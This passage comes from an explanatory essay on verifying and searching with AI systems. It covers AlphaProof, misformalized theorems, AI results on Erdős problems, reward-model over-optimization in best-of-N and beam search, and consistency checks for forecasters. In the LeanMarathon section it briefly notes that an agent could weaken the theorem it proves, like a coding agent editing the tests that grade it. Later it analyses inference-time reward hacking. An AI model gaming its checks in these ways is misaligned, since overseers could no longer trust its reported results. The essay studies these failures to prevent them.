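After its initial training, AlphaProof can use more compute on a problem by searching longer or by training further on that problem. Hubert and colleagues call the second method test-time reinforcement learning.

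For this method, Gemini writes variants of the target problem, such as special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps. It then writes more variants based on the most promising ones, for up to 15 rounds, until there are hundreds of thousands. A copy of AlphaProof trains on the variants and the target, and stops when it proves the target. The method doesn't need a solution to the target in advance, because the kernel can check proofs of every variant. Other forms of test-time learning treat a model's most common answer as correct, which can reinforce repeated mistakes.

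The table shows the share of problems AlphaProof solved in two sets. The Olympiad set, formal-imo, contains 258 past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. The Putnam set contains 189 problems from a contest for undergraduates.

| Average computing per problem | Olympiad problems | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU minutes of search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
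| 12 TPU hours of search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU days of test-time learning | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU days of test-time learning | 58.3% | 56.1% |

More compute gives AlphaProof more correct proofs, with no sign of over-optimization, because the kernel has no errors for the search to exploit. However, the compute needed for further gains rises steeply. On the Olympiad set, 360 times as much search added 10.5 percentage points.

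It is less clear how much of the later gain comes from learning rather than extra compute. The largest budget for test-time learning was 1,000 times the largest budget for search. If search had kept improving at the same rate per doubling of compute, it would have gained about 12 points over that range, while test-time learning gained 14.6. Search's gains might well have slowed, so the true advantage of learning could be larger, but the table doesn't compare the methods on equal budgets.

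AlphaProof was weak at combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangements. With the largest compute budget, it solved 75.7% of the number theory problems in the Olympiad set and 72.6% of the algebra problems, but only 20.3% of the combinatorics problems. Gemini also translated combinatorics problems least reliably, which may have given AlphaProof poorer training material in that field.

### The 2024 Olympiad and what has overtaken it

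AlphaProof attempted the 2024 IMO shortly after its problems came out, with a good deal of help.

| Part of the work | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Translate the five non-geometry problems into Lean | Human experts |
| Propose answers where a problem asked for one | Gemini, with 500 candidates per problem |
| Rule out wrong answers and prove the right one | AlphaProof |
| Solve the geometry problem | AlphaGeometry 2, a specialised program |
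| Award the points | Two mathematicians |

AlphaProof proved three of its five problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. Each proof took two to three days of test-time learning. With the geometry solution, the total was 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. AlphaProof solved neither combinatorics problem, and the experts had trouble even stating one of them in Lean. In a side experiment, the automatic translator correctly formalized all three problems that AlphaProof solved.

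Gemini could guess freely when proposing the 500 candidate answers because AlphaProof would try to disprove each one, with an exact verifier checking the disproofs. With ten minutes of search per candidate, AlphaProof eliminated 99% of the wrong answers on one problem and 98% on another, but only 7% on the hardest. If a learned evaluator had chosen among the 500 answers, more guesses would have meant more chances to pick a wrong answer that looked right.

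These results were the state of the art in 2024. A year later, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), a general-purpose OpenAI model scored 35 points on the 2025 Olympiad, enough for gold, and Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think officially matched that score. The OpenAI model wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the contest's time limits. It had no internet access or external tools, and three former medallists graded its work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*.

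General-purpose models have since begun to solve research problems. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) describes an OpenAI model that in May 2026 disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) reports that AlphaProof Nexus, a larger agent that uses AlphaProof as a tool, solved 9 of the 353 open Erdős problems it tried, for a few hundred dollars each.

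So a system can reach a gold medal without a proof checker in its search, much as MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess without the rules in its search. But MuZero still trained on the true results of its games. OpenAI disclosed little about how it trained its model, so the gold medal doesn't show that a system could learn to write such proofs without true results of some kind.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

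The kernel checks whether a proof matches a formal statement. It can't check whether the statement means what its author intended.

For example, no positive whole numbers satisfy a³ + b³ = c³, which is a case of Fermat's Last Theorem. Suppose someone asks AlphaProof whether such numbers exist, but the translation uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero. Then a = 0, b = 1 and c = 1 is a solution, and the kernel accepts the proof. The proof is correct, but it doesn't settle whether a solution in positive numbers exists.

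Mistakes like this are common. Hubert and colleagues had to correct a widely used set of test problems that included false statements and statements with contradictory assumptions, from which a program can prove any conclusion. Experts examined automatic translations of 50 representative Olympiad problems and judged only 60% correct. If the rate were the same across the training set, about 32 million of AlphaProof's 80 million statements would misrepresent the original problem.

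AlphaProof could learn from mistranslated statements because they were still math problems. When it uses 0³ + 1³ = 1³ to answer the question it received, it learns that trying zero can settle a claim that something exists, which is true and sometimes useful. The training label is correct for the formal statement. When a learned evaluator overrates a report, however, the label is wrong and trains the agent to repeat the error.

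A mistranslated training problem can still waste compute, for instance if it is too easy for AlphaProof to learn much from. The matchmaker limits this waste by dropping statements that AlphaProof has disproved and giving lower priority to those it proves every time.

However, a proof about zero is no use to someone who asks about Fermat's theorem. Hubert and colleagues could test some translations exactly by having AlphaProof prove that they were equivalent to experts' versions. But this requires an expert to have already translated the problem correctly. For a new problem, somebody has to read the formal statement and judge whether it matches the original problem.

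In August 2026, OpenAI released solutions to ten long-standing problems. According to Quartz, they came with a 249-page manuscript and Lean proofs containing no gaps. A mathematician who trusts Lean's kernel can concentrate on the ten formal statements and the definitions behind them, which is usually far less work than checking the proofs. But the definitions can be long, and an error in one of them can change a theorem's meaning without changing its wording.

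### What happened with the Erdős problems

A public website collects the hundreds of problems that Erdős left unsolved. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report that Google DeepMind gave 700 of these problems to Aletheia, an agent that checks its own work in ordinary language rather than Lean. Aletheia judged 212 of its answers potentially correct, and mathematicians could definitively grade 200 of those.

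| Judgement | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but for a misread problem | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

More than two-thirds of the answers that passed Aletheia's own check were wrong, and an exact verifier would have rejected all of them. It would have accepted the other 63, but 50 of those (79%) answered a different question from the one Erdős intended.

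Aletheia didn't have to misread many problems for this to happen. Suppose it misread 10% of the 700 problems in ways that made them easier, and solved 70% of those but only 2% of the rest. It would then have produced 49 correct answers to misread problems and about 13 to the intended ones. The true rates are unknown, but misread problems are often easy, so they are heavily overrepresented among the solutions. This is like the optimizer's curse, except that the errors are in the questions, so even a perfect check of the proofs wouldn't remove them.

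Many of the misreadings were avoidable. The website explains its technical terms, but Aletheia hadn't received these explanations and often chose a different standard meaning. Some errors were harder to catch. Aletheia correctly answered Problem 75 as written on the website, which asks whether a certain kind of infinite network exists. The experts then discovered that this wasn't the problem Erdős had intended. The website had copied it accurately from one of his papers, but he had misstated it there, so comparing the text with the source wouldn't have revealed the mistake.

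*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes a more successful case. The published problem was vague, and at first it wasn't clear whether an AI system's solution had settled the version Erdős intended. Mathematicians later accepted that AI had fully resolved the problem, and a search found no earlier solution.

An exact check would still have helped with the proofs. When five mathematicians graded Aletheia's first solution to problem 1051, four accepted it and one rejected it because a step relied on unnamed "standard" theorems. They still disagreed after discussing it. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes an agent that later translated a research paper based on this work into 8,513 lines of Lean. The developers fixed the target theorems in advance, in a separate file. An agent that writes both the theorem and the proof could make its job easier by weakening the theorem, much as a coding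 agent can edit the tests that grade it.

Feng and colleagues did not rely on Lean because only a tiny part of the research literature has been formalized in it, so a formal proof often can't use results that mathematicians take for granted. They also point out that an expert would still have to confirm that each formal proof addressed the intended question.

A proof checker can also help people find flawed formal statements. The Decoder reports that AlphaProof Nexus's agents were effective at catching flawed formalizations in the literature. If an agent proves an old conjecture in three lines, the statement probably needs checking. Lean Reservoir's *Formal Conjectures* describes a shared library of open problems in Lean, where contributors are encouraged to correct flawed statements. But these corrections depend on people who know the intended problem.

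### Which theorems are worth proving

The kernel applies the same test to a proof that 2 + 2 = 4 as to a proof of a famous conjecture. AlphaProof's matchmaker rates a statement as "interesting" if AlphaProof has hardly tried it, or if it succeeds on some attempts and fails on others. This rating mainly measures difficulty. It is a sensible way to choose exercises, but it has no connection with what mathematicians want to know. Hubert and colleagues leave mathematical taste and the ability to develop new concepts as open research questions.

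The Erdős results show that a correct theorem is not necessarily an important one. Of the 13 answers that addressed the intended problems, nine were to problems that already had solutions in the literature. Feng and colleagues judged that none of the other four was significant enough for a research paper on its own, and that some were at the level of student exercises. The count of new solutions was once nine, but it fell as people found earlier work. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of the field, still gives the count as five. The mathematicians spent longer searching the literature and confirming the problems' intended meaning than checking the proofs.

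The same questions arise on a much larger scale with OpenAI's release, on October 6, 2026, of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results had Lean versions. If each family has one main result, more than 200 had no Lean version. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes OpenAI's warning that some of the unformalized results could contain issues.

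The kernel catches mistakes like sign errors, so further formalization should make the collection more reliable. It won't show which results are new or important. People made those judgements, both before and after the model worked on the problems. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, many of which mathematicians had posed over several decades. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company then published the results it considered significant enough. An agent told only to advance mathematics would have to make these choices itself, and the kernel couldn't check whether it had chosen well.

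## Experiments on search guided by a learned evaluator

A language model working in ordinary language has no exact checker like Lean, so its search can only select whatever its evaluator scores highest. Researchers have measured how more search affects results in this setting, often using maths problems with known answers. They hide the answers from the search and use them afterwards to grade its output.

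Most of the evaluators in these experiments learned from true results, or from a judge that the researchers treated as correct. The systems are therefore more like MuZero, which trains on results but searches without them, than like an agent that never receives results.

### Scoring finished answers and partial ones

The simplest method is best-of-N selection. A language model writes N complete answers, an evaluator scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score.

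Beam search uses the evaluator earlier, while the answers are still incomplete:

1. The model writes several possible first steps.
2. The evaluator scores them, and the search keeps the best few.
3. The model writes several continuations of each path the search kept, and the evaluator scores them all together.
4. The search again keeps the best few, and repeats the process until the answers are complete.

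Beam search cannot return to a path it has dropped, whereas MCTS can. If each of ten selections independently has a 95% chance of keeping at least one path that leads to the right answer, about 60% of beam searches still have such a path at the end.

Researchers use three main kinds of evaluator for this work.

| Evaluator | What it scores | Usual training labels |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward model | A finished answer | Whether the final answer was correct |
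| Outcome value model | A partial answer, by its chance of ending correctly | Whether the final answer was correct |
| Process reward model | Each step | Marks for individual steps, from people or an automatic procedure |

An outcome value model serves the same purpose as AlphaZero's value estimate. A traditional process reward model may score the same step differently. For example, a first step that restates the problem is correct but brings the answer no closer.

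### How true quality rises and then falls

Measuring over-optimization requires a very large number of true judgements, which would be expensive to collect from people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true quality of an answer. They used this model to label the better answer in each of about 90,000 pairs, trained smaller evaluators (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on those labels, and then used the smaller evaluators to select answers.

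As N grew, the small evaluator's score for the winning answer kept rising. The true score rose at first and later fell. Gao and colleagues described the true score by

R = d · (α − β·d), where d = √(log N − (N − 1)/N)

The quantity under the square root is the KL divergence, which measures how far selection shifts the system's answers from the model's usual ones. The constant α sets how quickly selection improves the answers at first, and β sets how strongly the evaluator's errors reduce that improvement. True quality peaks when d = α/(2β).

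With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the formula gives the following results.

| Answers to choose from (N) | d | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 256 | 2.13 | 1.22 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Sixteen answers provide about four-fifths of the maximum gain. The decline after the peak is slow because d grows only with the square root of the logarithm of N. In this example, a developer who drew too many answers would mostly waste compute, although a larger β would make the damage worse.

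Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000. It predicted the new results well, which is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

Gao and colleagues think the fall happens mainly because strong selection finds answers unlike those in the evaluator's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout that data, the evaluator learns to reward length, and selection then favours answers that are far too long. Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall, because they reduce the gain from selection without reversing it.

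Larger evaluators reached higher peaks. More training data also helped, but evaluators trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. When a 6-billion-parameter model wrote the answers, selection improved them less than it did for a 1.2-billion-parameter model, because the larger model's answers were better to begin with, but both peaked at almost the same d.

This experiment treats the 6-billion-parameter judge's judgments as correct, even when they are mistaken. The results therefore don't measure any difference between those judgments and what people want.

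### How much search the training data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how the peak depends on the number of comparisons an evaluator learns from. Their theory treats the quality of each possible answer as an independent draw from a normal distribution. Each comparison involves two answers, so M comparisons provide information about at most 2M answers. Even a system that knew which of these was best couldn't gain more than the highest of 2M draws, which grows very slowly as M increases.

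Their upper limit on the gain is

σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the KL divergence from before, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Suppose σ = 1 and p = 0.01. With 100,000 comparisons, the gain can't exceed 3.9, and searching through more than about 5,400 answers no longer raises the limit. With 10 million comparisons the limit is 4.9, so a hundred times as much data adds about a quarter.

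To test the theory, Aouad and colleagues used a judge with 70 billion parameters and trained evaluators with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and selected from up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest evaluator, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 99.0% for log M and 80.3% for √M. These results are strong evidence that returns to data diminish steeply, but they barely distinguish √(log M) from log M. When the researchers added random errors to the smallest evaluator's training labels, log M fitted slightly better.

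The slow growth is a problem for agents that rely on search to make up for a weak evaluator. Collecting more preferences of the same kind raises the peak, but a developer soon needs enormous amounts of data for a noticeable improvement. The theory assumes that the comparisons are chosen in advance, without knowledge of which answers are good. Labelling the answers that a search finds might therefore work better, but Aouad and colleagues leave this for future work.

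They also found each peak by looking at the true scores, which a developer often doesn't have.

### Stopping at the peak

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) proposes HedgeTune, a method for finding the stopping point. HedgeTune uses a sample of answers that have both an evaluator's score and a true score to estimate how true quality changes with N and find the point where it starts to fall. The developer needs the true scores only once, for this calibration.

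The curve can have more than one turning point, although the method relies on a theorem that it has at most one, whatever the relation between score and quality. For example, suppose an answer at percentile u of the evaluator's scores (from 0 to 1) has true quality 1 + u − 2u¹⁰ + 0.5u¹⁰⁰. Best-of-N then improves from N = 1 to N = 2, gets worse until N is about 130, and improves slightly afterwards. The theorem does hold if quality rises with the score up to some point and falls beyond it, which is how people usually picture over-optimization, but a developer should still inspect the whole curve.

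Khalaf and colleagues also tested a softer rule, which picks each answer with probability proportional to e^(λ·score). With λ = 0 the choice is random, and with a very large λ the rule matches best-of-N. In one test they made the evaluator perfect except in its top 5% of scores, where a higher score meant lower quality. With about 50 or more answers to choose from, the softer rule with the best λ gave about 10% more true quality than best-of-N.

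A more realistic test used small evaluators trained on another model's preferences. Calibration again avoided the decline where there was one. When an evaluator disagreed with the true score from the start, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the evaluator.

Calibration uses true results from a sample of tasks to decide how far to search, and it can be trusted only on similar tasks. A developer who has calibrated a system on short factual questions doesn't know how much search will give the best results for a 50-page report.

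### Penalising unfamiliar answers

If the evaluator's worst errors come from unfamiliar answers, a system could lower those answers' scores. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) do this by training a second network to predict the evaluator's internal features on typical answers. The second network predicts poorly on unusual answers, so its error roughly measures how unfamiliar an answer is. The system multiplies this error by a weight and subtracts the result from the evaluator's score.

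The experiments used a language model with 3 billion parameters and selected from up to 512 answers. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, MATH-500 contains harder competition problems, and BIG-Bench Hard contains difficult reasoning tasks, mostly outside mathematics. The second network was trained only on GSM8K problems. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, first with the number of answers (N) that gave the best result and then with 512 answers.

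| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator alone | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
| Evaluator with penalty | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty raises accuracy by 9.6 percentage points at 512 answers. Some over-optimization remains, since accuracy still falls 1.5 points from its peak, although Yu, Wu and Block describe accuracy as rising throughout.

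The other two columns show results on unfamiliar problems. On both sets, the system did best when it ignored the evaluator and chose the most typical-looking answer. On BIG-Bench Hard, the answer the evaluator scored highest out of 512 was almost always wrong. The penalty prevented much of this damage. Without the evaluator, however, generating more answers brought little further benefit.

In one example, the evaluator ranked a long, wrong answer in the top 0.2%, and the penalty moved it to 996th out of 1,000. The answer also lacked the required format for the final number, so part of the gain may come from rejecting badly formatted answers. Rejecting answers for their format would help less on tasks where good answers take many forms.

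A developer also has to set the weight of the penalty, and needs problems with known answers to find out which weight works better. In one comparison on GSM8K, accuracy at 512 answers was 72.5% with a weight of 0.2 and 81.0% with a weight of 0.8. Yu, Wu and Block contrast their method with a stricter one by Huang and colleagues, which keeps the whole distribution of selected answers close to the model's usual distribution. The stricter method prevents the decline but seldom beats ordinary best-of-N with a well-chosen N.

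### When the evaluator guides every step

Best-of-N keeps any good answers in the pool even when it picks a bad one, but beam search can discard every good path before finishing any of them. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) measured how often this happens by comparing beam search with repeated sampling, in which the model writes many complete solutions without guidance.

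The experiments used two language models with 7 billion parameters each, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, on GSM8K and MATH. Each model generated solutions and was also the starting point for training the evaluators. The outcome value models were trained on 50 generated solutions to each GSM8K problem and 100 to each MATH problem, with each solution labelled by its final answer. The process reward models were trained on a public set of solutions with automatically generated labels for each step.

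The beam search generated eight possible next steps for every path it kept. The researchers varied the number of finished solutions from 1 to 32 and ran each experiment three times. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution has the right answer.

Guided search started well ahead of repeated sampling but lost its lead as the number of finished solutions grew. On GSM8K, process-reward guidance led by over 20 points with one solution, but it was behind with 16 and trailed by about 5 points with 32. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook value-model guidance at four solutions. Guided search still improved with more solutions, but more slowly than repeated sampling.

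The next table breaks down the MATH results for DeepSeekMath by difficulty, from Level 1 (easiest) to Level 5. The numbers are differences in coverage, in percentage points, and are positive where guided search had higher coverage. For each of the last two rows, the researchers removed that row's level from the training data, so its problems were less like those the writer and the evaluator had trained on.

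| Problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | Process model, 1 solution | Process model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, unfamiliar | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
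| Level 5, unfamiliar | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

With a value model, the deficit at 32 solutions grows steadily with difficulty and is even larger on unfamiliar problems. People would most want search to help on hard problems, since unguided sampling rarely solves them in a few attempts. The process models did even worse at 32 solutions. Yu, Li and Wang suspect this was partly because the models' training data had noisy and missing marks.

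### Why guided search loses its lead

To find the cause, Yu, Li and Wang examined searches in which the evaluator, a value model, kept 8 of 64 candidates at each step. They called a partial solution valid if the writer could complete it correctly in at least one of 4 attempts on GSM8K, or one of 16 on MATH. A search fails at generation if the writer produces no valid partial solution at some step, and at selection if it produces some but the evaluator discards them all.

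Between 77% and 89% of the failures came from selection. These figures probably overstate the evaluator's errors somewhat, because a path that succeeds once in 16 attempts counts as valid although it usually fails. But the pattern was the same across both writers and both sets of problems. Most failures occurred where only a small fraction of the candidates were valid.

Generating more candidates didn't fix this. Yu, Li and Wang examined the first selection separately, with up to 256 candidates. As the number grew, more problems had a valid path among their candidates, but the evaluator got only slightly better at keeping one, and sometimes got worse. Larger sets also contained more wrong candidates that could outscore the valid paths.

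They then tried selecting candidates at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be kept. A temperature sets how random the selection is. On unfamiliar Level 5 problems, the most random setting kept a valid path 11.2 percentage points more often than strict ranking did. If scores run from 0 to 1, this setting gives a candidate with a perfect score only about 11% higher odds than one with a score of 0. Near-random selection therefore worked better than following the evaluator's ranking, at least for single selections. On GSM8K, where the evaluator was more reliable, the same setting gained only 1.6 points.

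Like AlphaZero's network, these value models learned from true results, but the results came from solutions that the solution-writing model had produced without search. AlphaZero's training games come from its own search, so their results can correct the errors that search runs into. A developer could do something similar by running the guided search on problems with known answers and training the evaluator on the results.

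Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of such repeated labelling for systems that train against a learned score. By their formula, dividing the training into k rounds and renewing the evaluator before each one adds β·d·log k to the final true quality. They calculated this from their fitted curves under simplifying assumptions and didn't test it. The result suggests that fresh labels help most when the system has moved far from its original behaviour.

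### The problem of choosing the final answer

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any of a method's answers is correct. This is the right measure if a checker, such as Lean or a complete set of tests, can reliably identify the correct answer. Without such a checker, someone still has to pick the correct answer from the rest.

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a set per attempt. With 32 independent attempts, its coverage is 81%, but a random choice among its answers is right 5% of the time. Now suppose guided search covers 60% of the problems, and half of its final solutions to those problems are correct. A random choice among its final solutions is then right 30% of the time, six times as often, despite the lower coverage.

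Yu, Li and Wang acknowledge that their results measure coverage, which is only an upper limit on the accuracy of a single returned answer. Their experiment therefore doesn't establish that repeated sampling is better for an agent that must submit one report. It does show that the evaluator discards good options as the search grows. That would matter for such an agent too, but to benefit from repeated sampling, the agent would also need to recognise the good options among its samples.

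The comparison favours guided search because it matches budgets by the number of finished solutions. Beam search generated about eight candidate steps for every one it kept, so its lead with one solution comes partly from writing roughly eight times as much text. With equal compute, repeated sampling could have made about 256 attempts for every 32 finished beam-search solutions, and its coverage would have been further ahead.

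The choice of beam search also matters. Yu, Li and Wang used it because it is simple, and they note that MCTS can backtrack but needs more compute. In AlphaProof's search, for example, a low score delays a good path but does not eliminate it. An agent that can check its final result exactly has good reason to search this way.

### Scoring progress

Better process rewards can make guided search much more effective. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rewarding Progress* that an evaluator should score both how much a step improves the chance of success and how high that chance is afterwards.

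Suppose one partial solution has a 60% chance of ending correctly, and its next step lowers this to 55%. Another has a 30% chance, and its next step raises it to 50%. A search that compares only the resulting chances keeps the first, even though its last step was a mistake. If the search also adds the change in chance to each score, the first gets 0.55 − 0.05 = 0.50 and the second gets 0.50 + 0.20 = 0.70, so it keeps the second. Beam search keeps only a few paths, and rewarding progress stops them from all being continuations of the same promising start.

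The size of the improvement depends on which model finishes the solution. Setlur and colleagues measure progress with a separate model, which they call the prover. A very strong prover can succeed after almost any step and a very weak one almost never succeeds, so neither one's success rate distinguishes useful steps from useless ones.

For example, suppose a good step raises the original model's chance of success from 5% to 10%. For a prover that makes four attempts and keeps any correct answer, the chance would rise from about 19% to 34%, a much clearer difference. With 100 attempts, the difference would nearly vanish, because the chance would rise only from 99.4% to almost 100%. Setlur and colleagues found that even a prover weaker than the original model can help if its successes distinguish the steps well.

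The experiments tested evaluators trained to predict this progress, using models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. With the same compute, beam search guided by these evaluators was more than 8% more accurate than using an outcome reward model to choose among finished solutions. It was also 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient.

These results are compatible with those of Yu, Li and Wang. Setlur and colleagues measured the accuracy of one chosen answer, and both of their methods relied on a learned evaluator, so either could choose a wrong answer even when it had generated a correct one. Their work shows that using an imperfect evaluator to guide a search can work better than using it only to pick the final answer, but it doesn't show that their search would still beat repeated sampling if an exact check made that final choice.

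Their evaluators also depend on known answers. To measure a step's progress, the prover completes the solution many times, and a program checks each final answer. A developer could do the same for code with good tests. The prover could also finish a market analysis from any point, but the developer would have no reliable way to count the successes.

### Where guided search is worth using

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey research on tree search with language models in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*. They report that MCTS methods in mathematics and programming often gain 10–40% over greedy decoding, in which the model writes a single answer by always taking the most probable next piece of text. They attribute these gains to reliable checks, such as numerical answers and unit tests. In open-ended tasks without verifiable answers, search typically improves only marginally on strong single-answer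 methods.

Greedy decoding is a weak baseline because it uses far less compute than a tree search. Any method that made more attempts would probably achieve some of the 10–40% gain. Wei and colleagues recommend that researchers report the compute used for writing, scoring and checking separately, since published comparisons often combine them.

They also describe a persistent gap between learned process reward models and perfect verifiers, but give no figure. More search can reduce accuracy when an evaluator's scores are only weakly related to correctness. Search can also waste compute on easy problems, and an evaluator that uses a lot of compute may leave too little for exploring alternatives. They suggest spending roughly 20–30% of the compute on evaluation, and using simpler methods, such as choosing among a few finished answers, where search isn't suitable.

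The experiments support using a small amount of guided search on familiar problems, even when the evaluator makes many mistakes. With one finished solution, value-model guidance led at every MATH difficulty level. In best-of-N selection, most of the gain came from the first few answers. But on unfamiliar Level 5 problems, the lead was only 1.2 points. A developer who moves an agent to a new kind of task should therefore begin with less search, even if more search worked well before.

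Before increasing the search budget, a developer needs evidence that the evaluator still works on the answers that search finds. An evaluator can rank ordinary answers well and fail on extreme ones, so testing it on ordinary answers isn't enough. For a coding agent, the developer can run hidden tests on the programs the evaluator scores highest at several budgets, and stop increasing the budget where the pass rate levels off. For an agent that writes long reports, experts could grade the highest-scoring reports blind, but they would need to grade enough reports at each budget to distinguish a real decline in quality from disagreement among themselves.

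The models that wrote the answers in these experiments had at most 27 billion parameters, and Yu, Li and Wang didn't test whether larger evaluators would remove the failures they found. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that larger evaluators would at least help. But developers with a better evaluator also have reason to search further and give their agents harder tasks, where the evaluator's remaining errors may matter more.

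## Experiments on consistency without ground truth

A developer who doesn't know the correct answers can still check whether a system's answers agree with each other. If a forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 60% chance of no rain, at least one answer is wrong, whatever the weather. Several experiments have tested whether removing contradictions like this makes the answers more accurate.

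### Fixing one kind of inconsistency

Besides chess programs, Fluri and colleagues tested the forecasts of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, two OpenAI models from 2023 that newer models have long since overtaken. Most of the questions concerned events years away, so nobody could grade the answers yet. The researchers looked for violations of three rules:

- Negation: the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 1.
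- Paraphrase: the same question in different words should get the same answer.
- Bayes' rule: the probability of A given B, times the probability of B, should equal the probability of B given A, times the probability of A.

They then told the models to write out the opposite of each question and answer the two together, so either version would lead the model to consider the same pair. The table shows how often violations exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

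| Model and instructions | Negation | Paraphrase | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, original | 10.9% | 12.5% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4, with opposite question | 2.9% | 17.3% | 68.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, original | 52.6% | 30.8% | 68.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, with opposite question | 37.1% | 41.3% | 51.0% |

Fluri and colleagues take this as slight evidence that improving one kind of consistency doesn't necessarily improve the others. The samples were small. GPT-4's negation failures fell clearly, from 19 to 5 out of 175, but its failures on two other tests rose by only five questions each, out of 104 and 51. Chance could explain those increases, and GPT-3.5-turbo's Bayes' rule failures fell. The results give little reason to think that reducing negation failures improved other kinds of consistency, but they don't establish that it made them worse.

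A system can also be consistent because it follows a crude rule. In another experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, using a few facts about each. It was inconsistent in only 5% of cases, refusing bail to a suspect but granting it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse. Fluri and colleagues suggest that having so few facts made it easier for the model to apply simple rules, and point out that the decisions weren't necessarily legally correct.

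### What it costs to contradict oneself

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) measures inconsistency by how much money a trader could make from it. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.6 both to a candidate winning and to her losing. It would then pay 60 cents for a contract that pays $1 if she wins, and 60 cents for one that pays $1 if she loses. A trader can sell it both contracts for $1.20, pay out $1 after the election and keep 20 cents. A guaranteed profit like this is called arbitrage.

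If the forecaster never changed its prices, the trader could repeat this forever. Paleka and colleagues therefore assume that prices move with each trade. A trader who moves an outcome's probability from p to q earns log q − log p if that outcome happens. They measure the forecaster's inconsistency as the largest profit a trader can guarantee.

In the election example, the trader does best by moving both probabilities to 0.5. If the candidate wins, the trader loses 0.182 on the first contract, because log 0.5 − log 0.6 = −0.182. The second contract pays nothing, and the trader earns log 0.5 − log 0.4 = 0.223 for having raised the probability of that outcome from 0.4 to 0.5. The total profit is 0.041, and by symmetry it is the same if the candidate loses.

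For any probability p of an event and q of its opposite, the consistent probability of the event is

r = √(p(1 − q)) / (√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

With p = q = 0.6, the two square roots are equal, so r = 0.5. This answer is coherent whether the candidate's real chance is 90% or 10%. The formula uses only the forecaster's two answers, so it can't add any information about the election.

The repair brings a small guaranteed benefit. A standard way to grade a forecast is to take the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. On this measure, the forecaster's combined grade for the two questions improves by 0.041, the same amount as the trader's profit. But the grade for either question alone can get worse. If the candidate's real chance of winning is 65%, lowering both answers from 60% to 50% moves the second closer to the true 35% but the first further from the truth. Someone who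 asked only whether she would win would have received a more accurate answer without the repair.

### A forecaster that removes arbitrage

Paleka and colleagues built a program, ArbitrageForecaster, that makes such repairs automatically. It generates related questions, gets a probability for each from a language model, calculates the nearest consistent set of probabilities in the trading sense, and returns the adjusted answer to the original question. It can also repeat the process on its adjusted answers, a little like a deeper search.

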